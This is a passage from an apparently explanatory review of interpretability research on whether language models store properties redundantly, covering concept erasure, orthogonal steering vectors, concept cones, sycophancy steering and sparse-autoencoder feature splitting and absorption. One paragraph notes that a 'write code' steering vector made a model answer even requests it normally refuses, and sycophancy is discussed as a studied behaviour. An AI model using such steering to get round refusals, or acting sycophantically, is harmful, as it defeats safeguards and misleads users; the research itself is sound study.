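A linear edit may completely prevent linear probes from detecting a property but barely reduce a small neural network's ability to detect it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to the same kind of biography data, removing one of BERT's 768 dimensions. A nonlinear network still identified gender with 98.6 percent accuracy, down from 99.4 percent. LEACE had made the average activations for the two genders equal, but the activations still differed in other ways, such as their spread.

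Their own method first applies LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the two groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. After it deleted 518 dimensions, the network's accuracy was 59.7 percent, and after 618 it was 55.9 percent, close to the 53.5 percent from guessing. Accuracy in predicting a person's profession also fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent after 618 deletions. A better edit might need fewer deletions, so these figures are at best upper limits on the number required.

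The choice of measure matters even for linear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when two groups have equal averages. Suppose the score is always 0 for one group, while for the other it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second two-thirds of the time. A claim that an edit has erased a property therefore needs to specify the data, the type of reader and the measure of success.

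### What the counts in the refit study mean

These results change how we should interpret the counts in Jiang's study. For parity, Jiang deleted an average of 140 directions in Pythia-160M and 255 in Mamba-130M, compared with 66 to 100 in the small models. Jiang concludes that the two language models, which have six times as many coordinates as the small ones, hold parity "far more redundantly".

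The counts don't support that conclusion. One deletion could hide parity from linear probes in any of these models. The language models also had a higher limit on deletions (256 instead of 100), and Mamba's average of 255 mostly reflects that limit. Pythia's count had a standard deviation of 78 across four runs of the same model on the same task, so the count probably doesn't measure a stable feature of how the model stores parity.

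Comparing counts is more informative when they come from the same activations, number of examples, type of probe and stopping rule. If INLP takes 10 deletions for one two-valued property and 60 for another under those conditions, the second is harder for successive probes to exhaust. The cause could be copies, many weak signals or a larger gap between the read and write directions, and finding out which would take further experiments.

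Jiang's main findings don't depend on the counts. LEACE would test more cleanly whether the models use each property, because it would delete only one direction for parity and at most ten for the eleven possible bracket depths. Removing so few random directions should do little harm, unlike the 256 random deletions that damaged Pythia on bracket depth. If LEACE then caused a large drop, the cause would much more likely be the loss of linearly readable information than general damage. If it caused no drop, the model might still be reading the property nonlinearly.

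## Do many steering vectors with one effect show many copies?

Two perpendicular steering vectors that make a model do the same thing don't necessarily show that the model stores the relevant property twice. A 2024 search found more than 800 such vectors in one small model, and it is hard to believe that the model stores that many copies.

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, studied Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. The starting point was a vector from an earlier unsupervised method, which looks for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes later activations as much as possible. One such vector, of length 7, made the model answer in Python code, even when the prompt was a request it would normally refuse. The search for alternatives worked as follows:

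1. Add the original vector at layer 8 while the model processes a prompt, and record the layer 16 activation, averaged over tokens.
2. Create a new vector for layer 8 and adjust it by gradient descent until it gives nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After each adjustment, remove the new vector's components along the original vector and all the vectors found so far.
4. Keep the result and start again with another new vector.

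The search produced 1,558 vectors, out of a possible 2,048, before the new ones shrank towards zero. Jacob G-W read the outputs and judged that most vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, and that most after about the 1,030th did not.

A second check measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector and those under the original vector. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It stayed close to zero until about vector 700, then alternated between low and high values, and finally stayed high. This check covers only one token position, so it gives less information than the full outputs.

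The new vectors that work have a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W scaled some of them down to 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual.

### What could 800 vectors have in common?

Jacob G-W first considered redundant storage, but doubted that it would take 800 directions. The idea was that a model has to combine "code" with many other features, so it might store "code" in several directions and use whichever interferes least with the rest.

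Another possibility is that the long vectors push activations into regions they never reach in normal use, where the model happens to respond with code. The search put no limit on length, so it could easily have found such vectors. The vectors also work on other prompts, so their effect is unlikely to be a fluke of the training prompt. To help test this possibility, Jacob G-W proposed having the model write code many times without steering and checking whether its activations are large along the new directions. The post doesn't report a result.

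Readers of the post suggested that all the vectors might contain a small share of one true "code" direction. Simple geometry limits how large those shares can be. Let d be the true direction, with length 1, and let c₁, c₂, … be the cosines between d and the steering vectors. If the steering vectors are mutually perpendicular, then

c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ 1

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between d and a set of perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1. At most eleven of these vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with d, because 11 × 0.09 = 0.99 and 12 × 0.09 = 1.08. If 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with d, that cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

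A cosine of 0.035 is barely above chance, since a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.022 with d. The vectors' greater length partly compensates for this. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 pushes the activation by 0.7 along d, so the explanation works only if a push of 0.7 is enough to make the model write code.

If only the component along d matters, some random vectors should also make the model write code. The component of a random vector of length 20 along d has a standard deviation of about 0.44, and it exceeds 0.7 in roughly one case in 18, so at least 5 percent of random vectors of that length should work. The post doesn't report this test either, though it would be easy to run.

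We can also use the shared direction d to predict how closely a sum of the vectors aligns with it. Adding n perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √n. If each has cosine c with d, the sum's component along d is n × c, so its cosine with d is √n × c. With c = 0.035, this cosine is 0.16 for 20 vectors and 1 for all 800, so the sum of all 800 points exactly along d.

An early result seemed to contradict this, but the vector it used was too short. Jacob G-W averaged the first 20 vectors, and the model refused instead of writing code. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5, and even the individual vectors fail at length 7. After a reader pointed this out, Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the model wrote code.

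This is evidence against hundreds of separate copies that each need a strong push. In the rescaled average of 20 vectors, each contributes a push of only 4.5, which would be too weak on its own, so the contributions must add up somewhere in the model. The result also counts against another reader's guess that each vector stands for a different token common in code and mixtures of them therefore fail.

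The result is consistent with a shared direction but doesn't prove that there is one. A stricter test would measure how short a rescaled sum can get before it stops working. If all the vectors have equal components along the shared direction, the sum of 100 vectors has ten times the cosine with it that a single vector has, so the sum should still work at length 2.

Another reader compared the layer 16 activations that different coding vectors produced on a new, harmless prompt. These activations pointed in almost the same direction, while those from random vectors had low cosine similarity. The search was designed to match layer 16 activations on its own prompt, and this comparison shows that the match carries over to another one. Layers 9 to 16 turn hundreds of perpendicular vectors into nearly the same activation. The count of 800 is therefore better evidence of how many inputs these layers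 map to similar activations than of how many times the model stores "code".

### Why behaviour alone can't identify the vector

Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect even if the model uses only one direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and later layers respond only to the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, because 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1. Their second coordinates differ, but this has no effect on later layers.

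Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output ≈ α·J·v

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which J·v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v makes no difference, since

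J·(v + v₀) = J·v + J·v₀ = J·v

If the null space contains anything besides the zero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and we can't tell from the output which one we used. More prompts help only if they shrink the set of directions that have no effect on any prompt.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a real model has such a null space. J has many more rows than columns, with a row for every possible next token and a column for every coordinate, so it could respond at least slightly to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and found only 57 to 139 dimensions with appreciable variation. This measures the directions in which activations usually vary, which is different from the directions the later layers respond to. If each prompt supplied one activation, as their set-up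 suggests, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation. They acknowledge not checking whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

Their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the model with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and scored the texts with ready-made classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything under 0.2 as negligible. The average d over ten random vectors was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

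Getting the same effect after adding noise to a steering vector v is weak evidence that the model stores many copies of a property, because v plus noise still contains all of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. We would expect the same result even if v were the only direction that mattered. The researchers would have to steer without v to show that another direction can replace it.

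They came closer to this by comparing two ways of extracting a vector, the difference of means and the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most). The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d between the steered texts was never above about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet Cohen's d was only 0.19.

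Two vectors that do almost nothing will also pass this test, because the reported effect sizes compare the two steered models with each other but not with the unsteered model. A principal component also has no natural sign, so its negative would have been an equally valid choice. Steering with both signs would have helped show whether the vectors had much effect. If both signs gave the same sentiment as the difference of means, then most likely none of these vectors changed sentiment much.

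Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far steering moved the raw next-token scores, this time with a perpendicular vector as long as v. Adding this vector moved the scores 54 to 105 percent as much as v itself did, so it was not in the null space, where it would have had no effect. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further than adding the perpendicular vector did. In Qwen, the ratio of the smaller change to the larger was about 0.7. Ordinary geometry predicts this ratio, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to v moves it a distance of |v|, while replacing v with a random vector of that length moves it about √2·|v|, and 1/√2 is 0.71.

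In another test on different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the paper's threshold. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the classifier scores for these traits. That explanation is unconvincing because Cohen's d already divides by the standard deviation.

The proof supports caution about inferring a direction from behaviour, but the experiments don't show that steering directions are interchangeable. Sampling noise doesn't explain the ambiguity either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed differences of means for 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat from increasing numbers of examples, and the direction settled after about 150 pairs. Even when a method reliably returns the same vector, other vectors may also work.

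### Does the perpendicular part do anything?

A steering vector averaged over many texts rarely points in the ideal direction for any one of them. If the difference between the two directions lay in a null space, removing it would have no effect. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*.

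For each prompt, they recorded activations with and without an added instruction to express the concept. The difference between the two activations defines an axis for that prompt. They then split the steering vector into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and shrank the perpendicular part to zero in steps while leaving the part along the axis unchanged.

In Gemma, keeping more of the perpendicular part made the concept appear at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down at lower strengths. The perpendicular part therefore affects the output, but it isn't clear how much its exact direction matters, because shrinking it also shortens the whole vector. Replacing it with a random perpendicular vector of the same length would help separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

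Gao and colleagues named the hypothesis after the cylinder they picture for each text. The axis runs through the middle of the cylinder, and a plane perpendicular to the axis summarises the most important deviations. A deviation helps the concept appear at some angles in this plane, which they call sensitive sectors, and delays or suppresses it at others. They attribute the sectors to superposition, in which concept directions overlap, so a deviation can strengthen either the target concept or its competitors.

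They mapped the sectors by optimising steering vectors of 20 different maximum lengths for individual texts, then testing deviations at many angles. The helpful and unhelpful angles stayed much the same along the axis. But they could not predict the sectors from the axis. Texts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

Two vectors can change the same percentage of answers while succeeding on different texts, which complicates any claim that they have "the same effect". An average score would hide the difference, and Jacob G-W's closest numerical comparison used a single prompt.

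### A comparison with better controls

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, is a better test of whether nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared a vector made to steer sycophancy with three that weren't. The sycophancy vector was the difference between the mean activations for sycophantic and honest answers. The other three came from an existing library of roles. Each was the model's average activation while playing a Skeptic, a Judge or a Devil's Advocate, minus its activation as an ordinary assistant.

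The test used philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. The table shows how much steering changed the score.

| Steering | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
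| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, mean and standard deviation | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

On average, the role vectors had 68 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. The Gemma result is more convincing. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy considerably, so part of every effect there may be a general response to disturbance.

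In Gemma, adding the role vectors reduced sycophancy, and a small overlap with the sycophancy vector doesn't explain this. The role vectors' cosines with the sycophancy vector were zero or slightly positive, so adding one moved the model slightly towards sycophancy along that direction, if at all.

The vectors could still share some other direction. Two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them, so the bound that makes sharing difficult for 800 vectors doesn't prevent it for two. As Kelkar and colleagues point out, a low cosine doesn't show that two vectors work through different mechanisms. A natural next step would be to compare the activations the vectors produce several layers later, as Jacob G-W's reader did. A model might also become less agreeable in several ways, such as by becoming more doubtful, without storing "sycophancy" more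 than once.

Steering results often don't match the results of removing the same directions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) looked for the main directions of several kinds of sycophancy. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the change in behaviour, with scores of 0.98 and 0.86 for two kinds. Removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7 percent. The paper attributes this mismatch to redundant representations. Copies would explain it, but so would a distributed code or later layers that recompute the user's opinion from the prompt.

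*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) finds a similar gap but draws a more cautious conclusion. Its sycophancy direction gives real control over the behaviour but captures only part of what makes the model sycophantic in natural use. The experiments don't determine how many dimensions are involved.

### Concept cones

A concept cone is a way to look for several directions that pass both tests, adding and removing. Take k perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ of length 1. The cone contains every combination

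λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, this is a quarter of a plane. The claim is that every direction in the cone controls the same concept, including all the mixtures. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a direction should have the opposite effect.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for truth cones in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the directions toward three goals: adding a direction should turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, ablating it should turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and ablating it should barely change responses to unrelated instructions.

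They then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone, ablated each one at every layer and token, and counted how many truthful answers became untruthful. The table gives the average percentage for cones of one to five dimensions.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
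| Gemma-2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, five perpendicular directions and their mixtures all work. Yu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models have room for fewer, but some of the failures probably come from the search. If every direction in a four-dimensional cone works, then any two of its basis directions span a two-dimensional cone that also works. But in Qwen2.5 3B, the four-dimensional cone scored 78.9 percent and the two-dimensional cone scored only 45.1 percent. The same method did not find a meaningful cone for sentiment.

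Ablating just one of these directions changed nearly every answer, so they don't behave like spare copies. If the model had five copies of a statement's truth value and could use any of them, the answer should stay the same after one is ablated.

The ablation may also do more than remove truth, because it sets the projection to zero for every text, including any part that true and false statements share. If true statements have a projection of 10 and false ones 8, ablation removes the difference of 2 but also shifts every activation by at least 8, and that shift might make the model answer "No". The search favored directions with this effect, because the correct answer to a true statement was always "Yes" and the untruthful one always "No". A direction for agreeing or denying could therefore be mistaken for a truth direction. Using "true" and "false" as the answers made no significant difference,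 but these words also express agreement or denial. Asking the model whether a statement is *false* would distinguish the two kinds of direction, since the truthful answer to a true statement would then be "No".

Yu and colleagues also compared their directions with the difference of means. In Gemma-2 9B, only the first direction in each cone overlapped with it, with cosines between 0.12 and 0.23. The other directions had cosines of around 10⁻⁹, and Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of additional structure. But random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.017. Values millions of times smaller are rounding errors, so the procedure almost certainly forced these directions to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

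Studies of refusal similarly report several perpendicular directions that each affect whether a model refuses a request. One of them, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent and proposes a stricter condition. Under this condition, two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the other's strength across a chosen set of layers.

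This condition rules out cases where one layer writes the property along a, and the next layer reads a and writes the property along a perpendicular direction b. Steering along either direction has the same effect on later layers that read b, but ablating a before the next layer reads it also removes the property from b. If two components wrote a and b separately, ablating a would leave b intact.

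Yu and colleagues didn't test their truth directions for this kind of independence. Passing the test wouldn't establish that the directions are copies, because two unrelated properties can also be independent. If two directions were copies that could stand in for each other, we would expect ablating either one alone to do little harm and ablating both to do a lot. The truth cones can't show this pattern, because the first ablation already changes almost every answer.

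## When a sparse autoencoder finds several features for one property, what has been split?

Several latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary often seem to represent the same property. For example, one may respond to words that begin with a capital L and another to words that begin with a small l. Similarly, ten latents each cover part of the character count in Claude. Training can produce several latents for a property even if the model stores it along one direction, so the latents' separate decoder vectors alone don't show that the property occupies several directions.

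For an activation h, the standard training objective is

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the latents' activities)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. TopK versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k most active latents for each token. Neither objective rewards having exactly one latent per property.

Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Makelov and colleagues, which used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Two latents would be the natural description of such data, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every λ up to about 7.

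### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for capital and lowercase L in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they detect the letter.

Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when a specific property occurs only together with a general one, as "is the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". Suppose the model writes "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short". Consider a dictionary with two latents and a number δ between 0 and 1:

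- Latent 1 reads with the weights (1, −δ) and writes along (1, 0).
- Latent 2 reads with the weights (0, 1) and writes along (δ, 1).

For "sand", only latent 1 is active, and it rebuilds (1, 0). For "short", latent 1 has activity 1 − δ and latent 2 has activity 1, so the rebuilt activation is (1 − δ)(1, 0) + (δ, 1) = (1, 1). The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total activity for "short" is 2 − δ. The penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 is inactive on "short" and latent 2 writes both properties. If we require decoder vectors to have length 1, the total at δ = 1 is √2, or about 1.41, which is less than the total of 2 at δ = 0.

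The absorbed dictionary has two decoder vectors that contain "starts with S", although the model has one direction for it. The two properties are perpendicular here, so absorption doesn't require superposition. Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a small autoencoder trained on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

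A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first was active in a quarter of the samples, and the second was active in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent's vector had about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. Least squares predicts this ratio, since the best-fitting line through the origin for this data points along (1, 0.24). The latent mixes the two features because reconstructing both roughly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

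| | What happens | In a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several latents each cover some of the texts with the property | Usually more common |
| Absorption | A specific latent takes over the general direction, and the general latent has gaps | Worse |
| Hedging | One latent mixes correlated properties | Milder |

Changing the width reduces one problem but worsens another. Hedging declined as the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never disappeared. Shi and colleagues add that a latent that mixes properties is an error only if the model represents them separately.

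Some properties can't be separated by a sparse autoencoder of any width. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If all the latents in a group are active on two activations, they are also active on every activation on the line between them. So if examples with only the general property lie between examples that also have the specific one, any group of latents that are all active on the specific examples will also be active on the ones in between.

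### "Starts with S", except for "short"

The 2024 study tested absorption with prompts that asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many S words it detects, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", which the model could spell and a linear probe classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

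The decoder vector of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average wrong letter's, by more than 6. No other latent's effect reached 0.5.

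The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and ablated the remainder, which had no significant effect on the spelling. The model was using the component along the probe's direction, which the dictionary had divided between two latents.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In the broader comparison, it affected up to about 35 percent of the words the probe got right, averaged over letters, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. That figure depends on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting examples. It also leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes partial absorption by measuring how much other latents contribute when the main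 latents do not supply all of the activation's projection on the probe's direction.

### Penalising redundant latents

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats splitting and absorption as one kind of redundancy, in which a second latent takes over part of the first latent's direction. Ordinary sparsity penalties apply to each token separately, and on a single token the takeover always reduces activity. C2R adds a penalty that compares latents across a whole batch of tokens.

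Suppose a batch contains nine words that start with S, one of which is "short", and every feature has strength 1. Without absorption, the "S" latent is active nine times and the "short" latent once, for a total activity of 10. With full absorption, the total is 8 + √2, or 9.41, so the ordinary penalty favours absorption. C2R squares each latent's activities, adds them up over the batch, takes the square root, and sums the results for the two latents. That gives √9 + √1 = 4 without absorption and √8 + √2 = 4.24 with it, so C2R favours the solution without absorption.

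The method applies this penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and weights it by the squared cosine between their decoder vectors, so it doesn't push unrelated latents together. The table shows averages over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents. An output score of 1 would mean that replacing activations with their reconstructions doesn't change the model's predictions.

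| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter | Cosine with nearest decoder vector | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK (standard) | 0.191 | 1.096 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.067 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.058 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.038 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

C2R cut absorption by about two-thirds without worsening the reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries, in which nested smaller dictionaries must each reconstruct the activation on their own, had even less absorption but slightly worse reconstructions. C2R's lead over OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder vectors, is within the margin of error. C2R also reduced absorption in Llama 3 8B, from 0.147 to 0.041.

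The evidence on splitting is much weaker. Across 26 letters, the standard method produces 2.5 surplus latents in total and C2R produces one, and the confidence intervals overlap. The lower cosine similarity is not independent evidence of success, because C2R's penalty itself pushes similar decoder vectors apart.

The proof that C2R opposes absorption holds only under a condition that 88.1 percent of the absorption pairs in the trained dictionaries met. The comparison of penalties is also valid only if the reconstructions are equally good, which is possible with a fixed decoder vector only when the two features' strengths keep a constant ratio. Jin, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

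### When are two latents the same feature?

To decide whether a latent is redundant, or whether it reappears in another dictionary, we need a criterion for sameness. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three:

- Decoder similarity: do the latents write along the same direction?
- Activation similarity: are they active on the same texts, in the same proportions?
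- Causal similarity: does removing each one change the model's output in the same way on the same texts?

Two latents can have identical decoder vectors but an activation similarity of 0. This can happen when a dictionary splits one latent into pieces that cover different texts, because the pieces are never active together. If four pieces have equal shares of the original latent's squared activity, each has an activation similarity of only 0.5 with the original.

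The opposite case resembles the activation (y, y) with y equal to 0 or 1. One dictionary could reconstruct it with a single diagonal latent. Another could use two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), that are always active together. When y is 1, the diagonal latent has a total activity of √2 and the pair has a total of 2, so the diagonal latent has the smaller sparsity penalty. Training therefore tends to merge copies that always vary together, which makes a sparse autoencoder a poor tool for finding them.

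The causal similarity of two latents depends on both their decoder vectors and when they are active. If the rest of the model responded linearly, two latents that are never active together would have a causal similarity of zero, even if they had the same decoder vector. Two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors could have a causal similarity of 1 if they were always active together in fixed proportion and later layers responded to both vectors in the same way.

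Suvorikova and colleagues measure what share of one latent corresponds to another, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activity, then find a low-cost assignment of the weights in one dictionary to the latents in another. In two small dictionaries that differed only in their random initialization, one latent from each responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 percent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second latent's weight. So the first is nearly contained in the second, which also covers other material.

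The percentages depend on the texts and on the similarity measure, which was activation similarity in these experiments. They don't show that the latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

### A group of latents can cover a circle

Engels and colleagues used the splitting of features to search for multi-dimensional ones. A dictionary could represent a circle with a few latents along its main axes, but most points would then need two active latents. Giving each stretch of the circle its own latent lowers the sparsity penalty. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder vectors, which leads to a three-step search:

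1. Group the latents whose decoder vectors have high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, leaving out texts on which none of its latents is active.
3. Score the rebuilt points on the two criteria for reducibility, to see whether they break into simpler features.

Among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 small, the group for weekdays ranked 9th on the combined test, years of the 20th century 15th, and months 28th. In each group, the days, years or months lay around a circle in the correct order. For weekdays, the circle's two coordinates shared about 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation that made them most independent. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

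They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would get, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

For the intervention, they trained a probe to map activations at the weekday token onto a circle. They then moved the point, for example from Monday to Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. Moving the point elsewhere in the plane showed that Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

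The plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as the trained probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the researchers had found the plane, moving the point in it lowered the original answer's score, relative to the new answer's, to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe. At layer 6, the same plane gave −2.32, while the layer 8 probe gave 0.03. Apparently, this plane carries the weekday across several layers, while the probe relied on details of layer 8.

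These experiments show that the plane is enough to determine the answer when nothing else varies, but they don't rule out other copies of the weekday. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because the model might use other subspaces as a backup.

### Does the group come from the model or the dictionary?

C2R treats similar decoder vectors as a sign of redundancy, whereas Engels and colleagues treat them as a sign of a multi-dimensional feature. Each reading can be right for some groups of latents, so similarity alone doesn't show what a group represents.

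Training more dictionaries with different random seeds and sizes helps identify accidental splits. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Leask and colleagues in which 94 percent of one dictionary's latents had a close match in another trained from a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that didn't recur still tended to lie in subspaces that did, so we should compare the subspace that a group of latents spans as well as the individual latents. But a result that recurs across dictionaries can still come from the training objective. Absorption recurs because the sparsity penalty favours it, so changing the kind of penalty is more informative than changing the seed.

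Ablating the latents one at a time and then together can distinguish copies from a split, if we look at each text separately. Copies are active on the same text, so either can make up for the loss of the other. In a clean split, only one latent is active on each text, so nothing makes up for its loss. Averaged over all texts, a split can look like redundancy. If ten latents each cover a tenth of the texts, removing one has a small average effect and removing all ten has a large one. But the ten separate effects add up to roughly the joint effect in a split, while for copies they add up to much less.

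In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that one two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents that were active on mostly different prompts. Shi and colleagues found no study showing whether those latents have separate roles in the model.

The most direct check uses the raw activations. For "starts with S", we could compute the difference of means between S words and other words twice, once with the S words that activate the main latent and once with those that don't. If both differences have a similar component along the probe's direction, the latent's failure to activate on some S words is due to the dictionary. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues found circles in the raw activations of Mistral and Llama without using any latents, so that geometry isn't an artefact of the dictionary. Failing to find a group of latents is weaker evidence,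 because the result can depend on the grouping method. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping latents by which were active together succeeded.

Even a prominent direction in the raw activations may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for the direction along which activations varied most. Changing the activations along that direction had no effect on the output beyond the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the output used only two latents for it.

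## Why would training spread a property over several directions?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can make one direction look like several, but training could also lead a model to actually use more than one. Interference between features, noise from computation, correlations in the text and the need to tell many values apart could each spread a property over several directions. Limited room in the residual stream favors using fewer. Theory supports parts of each argument, but researchers have tested little of it on language models.

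### A second copy for a different reader

The interference that a component picks up from other features depends on its weights and on which of those features are active, so two components reading the same property can pick up different interference. Storing the property in a second direction could let each component read it from a direction where it picks up little interference.

Suppose c is a feature that is active only in computer code and p is one that is active only in prose. If the model writes a property y twice, the activation could be

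h = (y + c, y + p)

In code, p is zero, so a component that handles code can read y from the second coordinate. In prose, c is zero, so another component can read y from the first. If h held only one copy of y, as in h = (y + c, p), no component could separate y from c in code.

But c and p are never active together, so the model can do better by having them share a coordinate, giving h = (y, c + p). Both components then use the same copy of y.

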